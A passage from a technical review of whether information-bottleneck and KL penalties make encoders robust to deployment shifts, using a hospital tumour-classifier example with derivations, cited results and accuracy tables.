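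In an autoencoder, a flatter decoder can imply a steeper encoder. If the model reconstructs a feature well along one direction, the encoder's slope times the decoder's slope must be close to 1, so halving the decoder's slope roughly doubles the encoder's. The length penalty favours a flatter encoder, and the balance between the two effects depends on β. A later section covers robustness margins for whole variational autoencoders. If Hospital B discards the flat head delivered with the model and fits a new one to the noiseless means, it loses whatever tolerance the noise had trained into the old one.

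Noise on the input works differently. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it penalises the slope of the network's output with respect to the image. For one input x, a network output y(x), a target t, and noise ξ with mean zero and variance η², start from the expansion

y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + ξ y′(x) + ½ ξ² y″(x).

Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξ vanish, ξ² becomes η², and the result is

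E(y(x + ξ) − t)² ≈ E(y(x) − t)² + η² E[y′(x)² + (y(x) − t) y″(x)].

The term with y″ could be negative, which would make it unsuitable to minimise directly. Bishop's main step is to show that it drops out. At the minimum, y(x) equals the average target for that x, apart from a correction of order η², so y(x) − t averages to zero at every x to that order. This leaves the ordinary error plus η² times the mean squared slope. If η = 0.1 and the slope is 3, the noise adds 0.09 to the error.

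The result requires small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach that average. For classifiers, Bishop derives a similar penalty that weights the squared slope of the probability y by 1/(y(1 − y)). If the penalty is written in terms of the score from which the probability is computed, the weight becomes y(1 − y), so cases that the classifier gets right with high confidence add almost nothing to the penalty, as with latent noise.

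Bishop's slope is the slope of the whole network from image to output, which by the chain rule is the encoder's slope multiplied by the head's. Input noise therefore limits the encoder's slope where the head uses its output, but the encoder can still be steep in directions of z that don't affect the head's output. To penalise drift in z directly, training has to compare the vectors for the original and disturbed images, as Rajput's penalty does. Whether either method protects against a new scanner depends on whether the training disturbance covers the directions in which the scanner moves the image, a condition covered by a theorem in the next section.

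### How much information gets through

The encoder can't avoid noise and is penalised for enlarging its outputs, so it behaves like a noisy channel with limited power. The average KL penalty is an upper bound on the information in z, so raising β makes the channel carry less.

Alemi and colleagues measured how much a representation can be compressed before classification suffers. Their classifier read handwritten digits through a 256-dimensional bottleneck. At β = 10⁻³, its error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the plain deterministic baseline. The error rate rose sharply once β passed about 10⁻², where the information in z fell below log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten digits.

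The best results came with β between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², where the average penalty was on the order of 10 to 100 bits. This penalty is an upper bound on the information the encoder kept. If the best classifiers kept that much, they kept 3 to 30 times as much information as the label requires. In Achille and Soatto's bound, this surplus is the most information the encoder can keep about nuisances. A surplus of 6.7 bits, the low end of the range, would be enough to record which of 100 scanners produced an image. A penalty weight tuned for accuracy may therefore fall well short of the weight at which the theory guarantees that the encoder discards information about the scanner.

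In a two-dimensional version of the classifier, raising β made the encoder lose detail within each class before it lost the class itself, as the argument predicts. The noise around each image grew relative to the distances between images, so images of the same digit became hard to tell apart. At β = 0.1 the classifier still predicted well, but at a higher β the classes merged too and the encoder collapsed.

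A KL penalty can increase the number of dominant directions in a representation rather than reduce it. Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, added one to SimCLR, a method that trains an encoder to give two altered copies of an image similar vectors and different images dissimilar ones. Plain SimCLR tends to crowd its vectors into a few dimensions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the penalised encoder had almost twice as many dominant directions as plain SimCLR. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class version, its estimated information about the labels was lower than SimCLR's for the first 200 passes through the data and higher afterwards. The prior was uniform over a sphere, and the penalty seems to have done more to spread the vectors out than to remove information.

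### Which information goes first

*Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) gives an exact solution for what the bottleneck drops when the data are Gaussian. Suppose each slide has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the model must predict two targets, say the tumour's size y₁ and its growth rate y₂. The correlation is 0.9 between x₁ and y₁, and 0.3 between x₂ and y₂. The two pairs are independent of each other, and every variable has mean 0 and variance 1.

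The theorem of Chechik and colleagues implies that the best encoder treats the pairs separately. For each it outputs z = ax + noise, with noise of variance 1 and a gain a that sets how strongly the feature comes through. For a pair with correlation ρ, the two quantities in the objective are

I(z; x) = ½ ln(1 + a²)

I(z; y) = ½ ln[(1 + a²) / (1 + a²(1 − ρ²))].

Training minimises −I(z; y) + β I(z; x). Setting the derivative with respect to a² to zero gives

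a² = (ρ²/β − 1) / (1 − ρ²).

When β is larger than ρ², the right-hand side is negative and the best gain is zero. So the encoder keeps the first feature only while β is below 0.81, and the second only while β is below 0.09. (Chechik and colleagues put their multiplier on the other term of the objective, so their thresholds are the reciprocals, 1.23 and 11.1.)

| β | Squared gain, x₁ | Bits kept about x₁ | Squared gain, x₂ | Bits kept about x₂ |
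|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 3.17 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 421 | 4.36 | 8.8 | 1.65 |

Each feature's gain rises smoothly from zero at the threshold. Any positive β removes a feature with no correlation, so the penalty works as its supporters say on a pure nuisance.

The second feature carries about 0.07 bits of information about growth rate, so it isn't a nuisance, but the first carries 1.2 bits about size. The bottleneck discards the second because encoding it would raise the penalty by more than it would lower the rest of the loss.

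The penalty's effect on stability depends on which feature shifts. If the new scanner shifts one feature by one standard deviation, an uncompressed encoder that passes both features on at equal strength has a normalised drift of 0.25, whichever feature it is. With the penalty at β = 0.5, a shift in x₂ causes no drift, but a shift in x₁ causes a normalised drift of 0.5, twice that of the uncompressed encoder.

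The ranking of features depends only on correlations at Hospital A, so the encoder could keep a spurious feature, such as a scanner signature that predicts the label there, while dropping weak but real signs of disease.

Dropping weak features may also hurt prediction in general. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) explain empirical findings that ordinary training does better under shift when it uses all the available variables and not only the causal ones. They attribute this to hidden confounding, in which unmeasured causes influence both the inputs and the target, and the distribution of those causes changes between environments. They prove that good predictions then require relationships specific to each environment. A feature that looks dispensable at Hospital A may be a useful clue to such a cause at Hospital B. The paper studies which variables to use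 and doesn't test a KL penalty, but it undercuts the assumption that a model with less information is safer.

### With one target, the direction stays the same

In the two-pair example, the bottleneck can weaken one feature relative to another because there are two targets. In the Gaussian case, a model with a single target can't do this.

Let y be one number, such as tumour size, and x a vector of features, which may be correlated. The features have covariance matrix Σx, their covariances with y form the vector Σxy, and y has variance σy². Ordinary regression predicts y from w·x, where w = Σx⁻¹Σxy.

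Chechik and colleagues prove that the bottleneck's directions are the left eigenvectors of Σx|y Σx⁻¹, where Σx|y is the covariance of the features among slides with the same y. For a single target,

Σx|y Σx⁻¹ = I − Σxy Σxyᵀ Σx⁻¹ / σy² = I − Σxy wᵀ / σy².

Multiplying from the left by wᵀ gives (1 − R²)wᵀ, where R² = wᵀΣxy/σy² is the share of the variance in y that the regression explains. So w is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 − R². All the other eigenvectors have eigenvalue 1, so they add no information about y beyond w·x, and the bottleneck never keeps them. The encoder therefore keeps only w·x when β is below R² and nothing when β is above it.

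The paper's example is consistent with this. It has two uncorrelated features with unit variance, whose covariances with the target are 0.1 and 0.2. The regression direction is therefore (1, 2). If the target has variance 1, R² is 0.05 and the critical multiplier is 1/0.05 = 20. The best solution is zero at a multiplier of 15 and a vector along (1, 2) at 100.

The encoder's mean is then αw·x, where the number α depends on β, and the encoder differs from the regression only in this scale and in its noise. When the scanner changes the features by δ, the mean moves by αw·δ. Distances between patients also scale with α, so α cancels and the normalised drift is the same as the regression's at every β.

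A head trained on the noisy samples does make smaller predictions. Run on the means, it outputs the regression's prediction (measured from the average) multiplied by

(R² − β) / (R²(1 − β)).

In the illustration with β = 0.01, this factor is 0.81. The output moves 19% less when the scanner changes, but it also moves 19% less between a patient with a small tumour and one with a large one. Multiplying a deterministic model's output by 0.81 would give the same result.

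In *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, Tavakoli (2026) states that the optimal encoder for Gaussian data is a fixed set of directions multiplied by a set of gains, and that β affects only the gains. Tavakoli then examines how far this separation holds for other data. When there are finitely many labels, one can learn a representation without an information budget and control the rate afterwards, and the loss from doing so has an upper bound that depends on how much label information the representation has discarded. This suggests that in some cases one could compress an ordinary encoder's output after training, with little or no loss compared with training under the penalty from the start.

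Real encoders are nonlinear and learn from a finite number of slides. Many different encoders may fit those slides equally well, and noise or a penalty can influence which one training finds. The Gaussian calculation excludes this effect because it assumes linear structure and exact knowledge of the covariances. A KL penalty might therefore still help a tumour classifier, but compression alone can't be the reason, because the encoder in the calculation compresses without becoming any more stable.

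### What generalisation bounds prove

Some supporters of bottlenecks also appeal to generalisation bounds, theorems that limit the gap between what one measures on training data and what one would find on new data. For classification, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) points to an analysis of the bottleneck's role in this gap by Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023). Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, cites an older result by Shamir and colleagues (2010):

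|I(x; z) − Î(x; z)| ≈ O(2^Î / √N).

Here Î is how many bits of information z carries about x on the training set, and N is the number of training examples. Each extra bit doubles the possible error, so Fischer concludes that more compressed models should generalise better to similar test data.

The bound is small only if the encoder compresses heavily. For the standard set of handwritten digits, which has 60,000 training images, the right-hand side without its constants is 0.04 if the encoder keeps 3.3 bits, 4.2 if it keeps 10, and about 4,300 if it keeps 20. The digit classifiers of Alemi and colleagues performed best at roughly 10 to 100 bits, and the bound is useless over most of that range.

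Fischer hypothesises that compression makes a model more robust to adversarial images, and he tests this by experiment rather than proving it. His intuition is that a compressed encoder scales each feature by its importance for the label, so an attacker has to change an unimportant feature by more to have the same effect. The gains in the Gaussian example work the same way, and in both cases the scaling depends on correlations in the training data.

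The 2025 bound by Jeong and colleagues concerns the KL penalty itself. They consider every encoder in a class of networks with bounded weights and activation functions of limited slope. If the N training images are independent draws from one distribution, then with high probability

average KL on new images − average KL on the training images ≤ Õ(1/√N)

for all of these encoders at once, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. A corollary extends this to randomly altered copies of the images, provided that the new images are altered in the same random way. In short, an encoder that stays close to the prior on the training images will stay about as close on similar images. The theorem covers neither the accuracy of the predictions nor how far a vector moves when an image changes.

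The bound also has large constants, including a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible size of the encoder's output. If that size were 10, the factor would be about 11,000, and the bound would fall to 1 only with about 12 billion images, even ignoring the remaining constants. The bound is useful for its rate, 1/√N, and Jeong and colleagues use it to argue that the penalty doesn't weaken existing guarantees for contrastive learning.

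Their accuracy results show that the penalty doesn't reliably help even without a shift. SupCon is the version of contrastive learning that uses labels. Each figure is the percentage of test images that a linear head classified correctly from the encoder's output.

| Dataset | SimCLR | With KL penalty | SupCon | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.42 | 81.48 | 93.60 | 93.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.56 | 54.58 | 70.79 | 71.66 |
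| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.95 | 37.70 | 57.60 | 48.30 |
| STL-10 | 60.44 | 60.11 | 75.88 | 75.76 |
| Caltech-256 | 43.14 | 48.50 | 87.06 | 83.06 |

The penalised encoder did better in five of the ten comparisons and worse in the other five. The largest difference was a loss of 9.3 points. Jeong and colleagues attribute the losses among the SupCon models to the KL term hurting performance on datasets that are more complex or have fewer samples.

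These bounds cover only data from the training distribution, so they don't apply to Hospital B. Two encoders could give identical outputs for every image Hospital A could produce, but very different outputs for images with a stain that only Hospital B uses. They would have the same training loss, KL penalty and generalisation bound, even if one worked perfectly at Hospital B and the other failed on every slide.

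A guarantee for Hospital B needs an assumption that links the two hospitals. If no kind of slide is more than three times as common at Hospital B as at Hospital A, and both hospitals label slides by the same rule, then for any loss that can't be negative, the average loss at Hospital B is at most three times the average at Hospital A. This bound holds for both deterministic and probabilistic encoders, and the assumption fails for both if Hospital B uses a stain that Hospital A has never used.

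## Which deployment shifts the penalty can cover

Before anyone trains a model, staff at Hospital B know their own scanner and stain, and they can usually scan some slides, even if the slides are unlabelled. This is often enough to judge whether a penalty on the encoder could help. The penalty must make the encoder less sensitive to whatever changes at Hospital B while preserving the features the diagnosis depends on.

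### Covering the directions that move

Rajput proves a condition for linear encoders. Suppose an encoder computes a single number z = w·x from two features of a slide, tissue density and brightness, and training without a penalty gives the weights v = (0.8, 0.6). If Hospital B's scanner changes the brightness by a random amount with a mean square of 1 but does not change the density, the drift is 0.6² × 1 = 0.36.

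The penalty in the theorem is λwᵀΣ′w. The matrix Σ′ sets how heavily training penalises sensitivity to each direction of the input, and λ is the penalty weight. Rajput represents the task loss by the squared distance from the unpenalised weights, so training minimises

½‖w − v‖² + λwᵀΣ′w.

Setting the gradient to zero gives w − v + 2λΣ′w = 0, and therefore

w = (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹v.

If Σ′ penalises only brightness, with strength 1, the density weight stays at 0.8 and the brightness weight becomes 0.6/(1 + 2λ). At λ = 2, the brightness weight is 0.12 and the drift falls from 0.36 to 0.0144. If Σ′ penalises only density, the brightness weight stays at 0.6 and the drift stays at 0.36 for any λ.

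Let Δ be the change in the input at deployment and Σ_task = E[ΔΔᵀ]. In general, the drift goes to zero for every v as λ → ∞ if and only if Σ′ penalises every direction of movement in Σ_task. A penalty that misses a direction has zero gradient with respect to the encoder's sensitivity there, so only the task loss can reduce that sensitivity. An encoder can pass every test shift its developers thought of and still drift in a direction they didn't test, however large λ is.

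An even penalty, Σ′ = cI, covers all directions and needs no knowledge of the shift. Every weight shrinks by the same factor, and the drift is

D = D₀ / (1 + 2λc)²,

where D₀ is the drift without a penalty. With D₀ = 0.36 and c = 1, the drift is 0.09 at λ = 0.5, 0.0144 at λ = 2 and 0.0036 at λ = 4.5. Rajput recommends the even penalty as the default when nobody knows which directions will move. Aiming the penalty well lowers the drift further, but for large λ any two penalties that cover all the moving directions differ only by a constant factor.

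### Shrinking the signal along with the drift

The even penalty divides the density and brightness weights by the same factor, so it does not change the normalised drift, which is the drift divided by the mean squared distance between two random slides. The table uses λ = 2 and assumes that both features have variance 1 at Hospital A and are uncorrelated.

| Penalty | Weights | Drift | Distance between slides | Normalised drift |
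|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | 2.00 | 0.18 |
| Even | (0.16, 0.12) | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| On brightness only | (0.8, 0.12) | 0.014 | 1.31 | 0.011 |
| On density only | (0.16, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

Only the penalty on brightness improves the ratio. The penalty on density more than doubles it, because it removes signal and leaves the drift.

Rajput acknowledges the scaling problem. In his linear result, he addresses it by holding the head fixed while the encoder trains, so the head can't undo the shrinking. Lower drift then means the model's output changes less when the scanner changes, but the output also differs less between patients. For example, if the fixed head predicts a tumour whenever z is above zero, dividing every z by 5 changes no diagnosis at either hospital.

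An even penalty can do better than this if brightness varied little at Hospital A. The simplified task loss counts errors in the two weights equally, but a wrong weight on a feature that hardly varies adds little to a squared error averaged over real slides. If uncorrelated features have different variances, the even penalty multiplies the weight on a feature with variance s by s/(s + 2λc). With s = 1 for density, s = 0.1 for brightness and 2λc = 1, the density weight halves to 0.4, but the brightness weight falls to about 0.055.

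The theorem covers only linear models and penalties on the encoder's slope with respect to its input. The KL penalty acts on the latent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But for a linear encoder with fixed noise and centred features, the part of the KL term that depends on w is half the mean square of z, or ½wᵀSw, where S is the covariance matrix of Hospital A's features. This acts as a slope penalty with Σ′ proportional to S, so it penalises each direction in proportion to how much Hospital A's slides vary along it. Minimising the squared error plus β times this term gives w = v/(1 + β), which shrinks every feature's weight by the same factor.

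| Penalty, with brightness variance 0.1 | Weights | Drift | Normalised drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Even penalty on slopes, 2λc = 1 | (0.4, 0.055) | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| KL penalty with fixed noise, β = 1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.09 | 0.27 |

This agrees with the result for the single-target Gaussian bottleneck, where compression never changed the normalised drift. If brightness doesn't vary at Hospital A, the even penalty sets its weight to zero, while the KL penalty and the task loss both leave that weight at its initial value. So in a linear model, adding a little input noise protects against a scanner effect that hardly occurred in training, but adding a KL penalty doesn't.

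### What the deep-network experiments found

To test the predicted ordering in neural networks, Rajput used small pictures of clothing and added random noise in 16 known directions at test time. One set of models used hard projection, which makes a model completely insensitive to the chosen directions. Another was trained with an ordinary penalty of moderate weight. The figures are percentages of noisy test images classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

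| Method | No penalty | Wrong directions | Even | Right directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard projection | 39.9 | 44.1 | 65.5 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary penalty | 44.0 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 64.6 |

Hard projection gives the ordering the theorem predicts, including when Rajput estimated the 16 directions from data (76.2% for the right directions, 67.7% for the even version). But most people would use the ordinary penalty, and its aim hardly mattered. Drift along the noisy directions fell to about a fifth of its unpenalised value under all three penalties, and was lowest under the wrongly aimed one. Rajput points out that the floor in the theorem is a limit for very large λ. Even so, the wrongly aimed penalty remained competitive when he raised λ from 2 to 128. The ordinary penalty seems to have made these networks less sensitive in general, including in directions it didn't target.

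The choice of what to penalise mattered more in a test on program code, where the task was to recognise two pieces of code as equivalent after variables had been renamed. A model penalised for sensitivity to names kept 94% of its accuracy after renaming, compared with 83% for ordinary training and 74% for a model penalised for sensitivity to the meaningful parts of the code. This test was run only once. In estimating depth from photographs under changes of lighting and colour, however, the deliberately mismatched penalty had the lowest error (0.211, against 0.215 for the matched penalty and 0.242 for none).

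Across seven domains, all 15 of Rajput's main scores improved under some penalty. The penalty that helped differed from task to task, so the count doesn't show that any one of them helps in general. The even penalty clearly hurt in one case, a task of locating people's joints in photographs. It raised accuracy on clean images from 47.4% to 51.6% but lowered it from 34.0% to 28.0% when something hid a large part of the image. The theory assumes a random change added to the input, and covering part of a picture is a different kind of change. None of these experiments used a KL penalty to a prior.

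### When the feature that moves also predicts the label

If the feature that shifts was useful at Hospital A, covering it removes drift only by making predictions there less accurate. Rajput proves this for a Gaussian model in which a nuisance contributes to the target with coefficient ρ, deployment disturbs the nuisance with variance σ², and the head's slope is at most L. Any encoder that predicts as well as possible on the training distribution has a drift of at least σ²ρ²/L². With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and L = 1, this minimum is 0.25.

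The same conflict occurs in classification. Suppose tumour and healthy slides are equally common. At Hospital A, colour matches the label on 90% of slides and shape on 75%, and their errors are independent. At Hospital B, colour is uninformative, but shape still matches the label on 75% of slides.

Colour carries 0.53 bits about the label at Hospital A and shape carries 0.19, so an encoder with room for only one feature keeps colour. Adding shape to colour gives z only 0.07 more bits about the label but 0.88 more bits about the input. If the encoder must keep each feature whole or drop it, the bottleneck objective therefore selects colour alone for any β between about 0.08 and 0.53.

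With a smaller β the encoder keeps both features, but this doesn't help the frozen head. The best head for Hospital A gives colour a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 and shape a weight of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.1, so it follows colour whenever the two disagree. It scores 90% at Hospital A and 50% at Hospital B, the same as a head that uses only colour. If Hospital B refits the head, the encoder that kept both features reaches 75%, while the encoder limited to colour stays at 50%.

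Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, give a formula that separates these two kinds of failure. They measure error as the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities for an image and the model's probabilities, and prove that

error at B ≤ I_B(x; y|z) + KL(p_B(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)).

The term I_B(x; y|z) is the information loss, which is the information about the label at Hospital B that is in the image but not in z. The KL term is the latent error, the mismatch between the head's probabilities q(y|z) and the correct ones for that z. Refitting the head can remove the latent error but can't recover lost information. For a deterministic encoder the two sides are equal, so the example can be worked out exactly.

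| Encoder keeps | Accuracy at A | Frozen head at B | Refitted head at B | Information loss (bits) | Latent error, frozen head (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Both | 90% | 50% | 75% | 0 | 0.61 |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |

The best encoder for Hospital B has discarded colour and loses 15 points at Hospital A as a result. Federici and colleagues prove that if the relation between input and label differs between training and deployment, an encoder can reduce the latent error only by discarding something that predicts the label in training. A bottleneck does discard features, but they point out that it does so "blindly", and that discarding the wrong ones can make the mismatch worse. In the table, dropping shape raises the total error of the frozen model from 0.61 to 0.93 bits.

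If shape had been the feature that failed, the encoder limited to colour would have been unaffected. The frozen model with both features would also have kept its 90% accuracy, but its confidence would have been wrong. So even in the case that suits the penalty, the gain here is in calibration rather than accuracy.

Federici and colleagues trained variational bottlenecks on three versions of a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, in which colour predicts the label in training but is misleading in testing. As they raised the penalty weight, the networks didn't follow the theoretical path for an ideal bottleneck. Which information a network lost first (colour, digit or writing style) depended on its architecture. Methods that were also given each training image's environment did better than the bottleneck on the original version. But on a version where some digits were more common in some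 environments, two such criteria did no better than the bottleneck, so information about the environments helped only when the method suited how the data was generated.

### Comparing latents with a prior or with deployment data

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that does extend to a new site. Write p_A(z) and p_B(z) for the latents pooled over each hospital's slides. If the loss on any single slide is at most M, then

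loss at B ≤ loss at A + (M/√2) √(KL(p_B(z) ‖ p_A(z)) + K),

where K is the average KL divergence between the label probabilities for a given z at the two hospitals. Suppose M = 3, the loss at Hospital A is 0.2, and K = 0. If the divergence between the two pools is 0.5 nats, the bound is 1.7. If training brings the divergence down to 0.02, the bound falls to 0.5.

This KL term compares deployment latents with training latents, whereas the usual penalty compares training latents with a prior. Either can be zero while the other is large. With a standard normal prior, if Hospital A's pooled latents match the prior exactly and Hospital B's follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, the divergence between the hospitals is 2 nats. If both pools instead follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1, each is 12.5 nats from the prior, but the divergence between them is zero.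 A model can therefore satisfy the usual penalty at Hospital A without reducing this bound.

Nguyen and colleagues need unlabelled images from the new site to reduce the right KL term. At each training step they take a batch from each site and treat the latents in each batch as a mixture of the encoder's Gaussians. This makes the divergence easy to estimate, which is their main reason for using a probabilistic encoder. They also tested a probabilistic encoder without the alignment. In the table, "MMD" is an older alignment method that compares two sets of vectors using Gaussian kernels. The figures are the percentages of images from the new site that were classified correctly.

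| Training | Rotated digits | Digits from another source | From 3D renderings to real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, no alignment | 58.4 | 64.6 | 39.1 |
| Probabilistic, no alignment | 56.7 | 65.6 | 37.2 |
| Deterministic, MMD alignment | 68.6 | 89.7 | 62.8 |
| Probabilistic, KL alignment | 86.4 | 96.0 | 70.6 |

Without alignment, the probabilistic encoder did about as well as the deterministic one. This probabilistic encoder had no penalty towards a prior, so the comparison measures only the effect of learned sampling noise. A deterministic encoder with alignment beat the unaligned probabilistic encoder by 12 to 26 points. Most of the benefit evidently came from using images of the new site. A penalty towards a fixed prior doesn't require those images, but it can't replace them.

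Alignment is also limited because we can't measure K during training without labels from Hospital B. Nguyen and colleagues prove that K is no larger than the same quantity computed on the images themselves, but their proof assumes that z keeps all the label information at Hospital A and that every combination of image and label at Hospital B also occurs at Hospital A. They acknowledge that alignment won't help when the relation between input and label changes a lot. Alignment can also do harm when class frequencies change. If 10% of Hospital A's slides contain tumours and 30% of Hospital B's do, an encoder that separates the classes well can match the two pools only by giving some tumour slides the vectors of healthy ones.

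### When a bottleneck provably helps

A bottleneck removes an unreliable feature if a reliable one makes it redundant. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) give an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal to ½ or −½ after centring. The sign of x₁ always gives the correct label. The sign of x₂ usually agrees with the label in training, but x₂ can take any value in deployment.

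Any classifier that uses the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ makes no training errors if w₁ > |w₂|. With w = (1, 0.8), a deployment example with x₁ = ½ and x₂ = −1.5 scores 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which has the wrong sign. Only w₂ = 0 is safe against every change in x₂. More training environments of the same kind don't help, because all these classifiers make no errors in any of them.

When w₂ = 0 and w₂ = 0.8 give equally accurate predictions, a bottleneck can break the tie by favouring the score that carries less information about the input. With w₂ = 0, the score takes two values and carries 1 bit. With w₂ = 0.8, it takes four values and carries 1.47 bits if x₂ agrees with the label 90% of the time, so minimising information favours dropping x₂. This doesn't work in the colour and shape example, because shape alone doesn't determine the label, so colour improves the predictions at Hospital A.

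For such cases, Ahuja and colleagues add an invariance condition, which requires the same head to be the best possible in every training environment. Suppose Hospital A has two laboratories, and colour matches the label on 95% of slides in one and 85% in the other. The best weight on colour is 2.9 in the first laboratory and 1.7 in the second, so no head that uses colour is best in both. The best weight on shape is 1.1 in both. Invariance therefore rules out colour, as long as someone recorded which laboratory prepared each slide.

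Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear models, combining a bottleneck with invariance works whether or not the reliable features contain everything the input reveals about the label. In classification, the reliable features must also stay within the range they had in training. Otherwise many decision boundaries can fit the training data equally well, and no algorithm can identify which is correct outside that range. The number of environments required can also be a practical obstacle. An earlier guarantee for invariance in linear regression, which they restate, needs more than 2d environments for d input features, so 100 features would require more than 200 laboratories.

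They report that the combined method worked on a set of linear tests and several real datasets. In earlier experiments on coloured digits, they say, invariance alone gave a 50% improvement over ordinary training when colour held label information that the digit lacked, and no improvement when the digit contained all the label information. A later paper, *Conditional entropy minimization principle*, also combines invariance with an objective related to the bottleneck, and claims to prove that this filters out spurious features under certain assumptions. These results support using a bottleneck together with environment labels, but they give little support to a KL penalty on data from a single hospital.

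### Judging a shift before training

Hospital B can check much of this in advance if it scans a few dozen of Hospital A's slides on its own scanner. The differences between paired scans, measured in the features of any existing encoder, show which directions shift between scanners. Hospital A's data alone is then enough to measure how much its slides vary along those directions and how well a head given only those directions predicts the label. If the head predicts well, the penalty will probably preserve the features that will fail at deployment. If it does no better than chance and the slides hardly vary along those directions, adding noise to the input is a better choice than a KL penalty.

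The paired scans may not reveal a clear set of directions. In Rajput's work with photographs of office objects, the strongest directions he selected were only slightly stronger than the rest. Using them lowered a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.5%.

The table below applies to an encoder trained to predict the label rather than reconstruct the image, using only data from Hospital A and a KL penalty to a fixed prior.

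| What changes at Hospital B | Expected effect of the KL penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A feature that varied at Hospital A but didn't predict the label | May help | Encoding the feature raises the penalty without improving the prediction |
| A feature that predicted the label weakly | May reduce drift, with some loss of information | Compression drops weak predictors first |
| A feature that predicted the label strongly | No help, and possibly harm after refitting | The encoder keeps this feature and may drop more reliable ones |
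| A feature that hardly varied at Hospital A | Little or none | The penalty barely acts on directions without variation in training |
| Part of the image disappears, for instance through blur or an obstruction | None for the lost information | No encoder can recover what the image doesn't contain |
| Class frequencies | None | Each slide keeps its vector, and the head needs the adjustment |
| The relation between input and label | None that one can count on | Hospital A's labels don't reveal the new rule |
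| Inputs outside the training range | Unpredictable without a test | Neither the task loss nor the penalty directly constrained the encoder there |

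## Evidence from classifiers trained with an information bottleneck

The claim is easiest to test with image classifiers, by training one network with a bottleneck and a similar one without it, then giving both the same altered images. Most of the experiments below are from 2016 to 2023 and are now dated. They used small networks, mostly trained from scratch, whereas Hospital B would probably start from a large pretrained encoder. Several also compared bottlenecks only with each other, so the baseline needs checking each time.

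### The 2016 results

The bottleneck digit classifier of Alemi and colleagues had an error rate of 1.13%, against 1.38% for a plain network, a difference of 25 digits on the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set. They also trained the plain network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and with a penalty on overconfident predictions. These reached 1.34% and 1.36%. Other researchers had already reached 1.17% with the confidence penalty, and Alemi and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to slightly different settings. A change of settings therefore moved one method's error rate by 0.19 points, which is about three-quarters of the bottleneck's 0.25-point gain over the plain network.

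The robustness results looked far more impressive. The fast gradient sign attack brightens or darkens each pixel by a fixed amount ε, choosing whichever direction raises the loss. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this attack cut the plain network's accuracy to about 5% at ε = 0.35 and 1% at ε = 0.5. A slower attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, reduced the accuracy of the plain and dropout networks to 0%. The bottleneck classifiers did much better against both attacks over a broad range of β.

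Compression can't have caused all of this robustness, because much of it remained as β approached zero, where the KL penalty disappears. Alemi and colleagues attribute the remaining robustness to their classifier's architecture. With a Gaussian encoder and a linear head, the model behaves approximately like a quadratic classifier, and earlier theory had shown that quadratic classifiers can resist attacks better than linear ones.

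They also ran an early test on a frozen encoder pretrained on ImageNet (about a million photographs in 1,000 classes). They extracted its 1,536-number representation of each image and trained new layers on top, with and without a bottleneck. They then used the attack to try to make the model label 30 photographs as soccer balls.

| Layers on top of the frozen encoder | Accuracy | Information kept | Attacks that produced "soccer ball" |
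|---|---|---|---|
| The network's original final layer | 80.4% | Not estimated | All |
| New layers, deterministic | 78.75% | Not estimated | All |
| New layers, bottleneck with β = 0 | 78.87% | Over 10,000 bits | Not tested |
| New layers, bottleneck with β = 0.01 | 80.12% | About 45 bits | 17 of 30 |

The model trained with the penalty beat the deterministic layers by more than a point of accuracy while keeping a tiny fraction of the information, but the original network was more accurate than either. Alemi and colleagues suspect that insufficient training or poor settings caused the shortfall, so the deterministic baseline was probably weak too. The attack had to change the photographs more than twice as much to fool the original network as to fool that baseline (an average distance of 14.43 against 6.45), and even more to fool the bottleneck model (43.27). Many of the 13 failed attacks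 still made the bottleneck model give a wrong label, though not the intended one.

### A reference distribution for each class

With a standard normal prior, the penalty charges an encoder for separating the classes, which is the very thing it has to do. The conditional entropy bottleneck avoids this by giving each class its own reference distribution. Training minimises

E[−log q(y|z) + e^(−ρ) log (p(z|x) / q(z|y))].

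Here p(z|x) is the encoder, q(y|z) is the head, and q(z|y) is a learned distribution of latents for class y. The number ρ sets the penalty weight, e^(−ρ), so a lower ρ means stronger compression: the weight is 0.007 at ρ = 5 and 1 at ρ = 0. The average of the logarithm is an upper bound on

I(x; z|y) = I(x; z) − I(y; z),

the information z holds about the image beyond the label. Up to a rescaling of the weight, the exact objective is the same as that of the ordinary bottleneck. The two methods differ in how tightly they approximate it.

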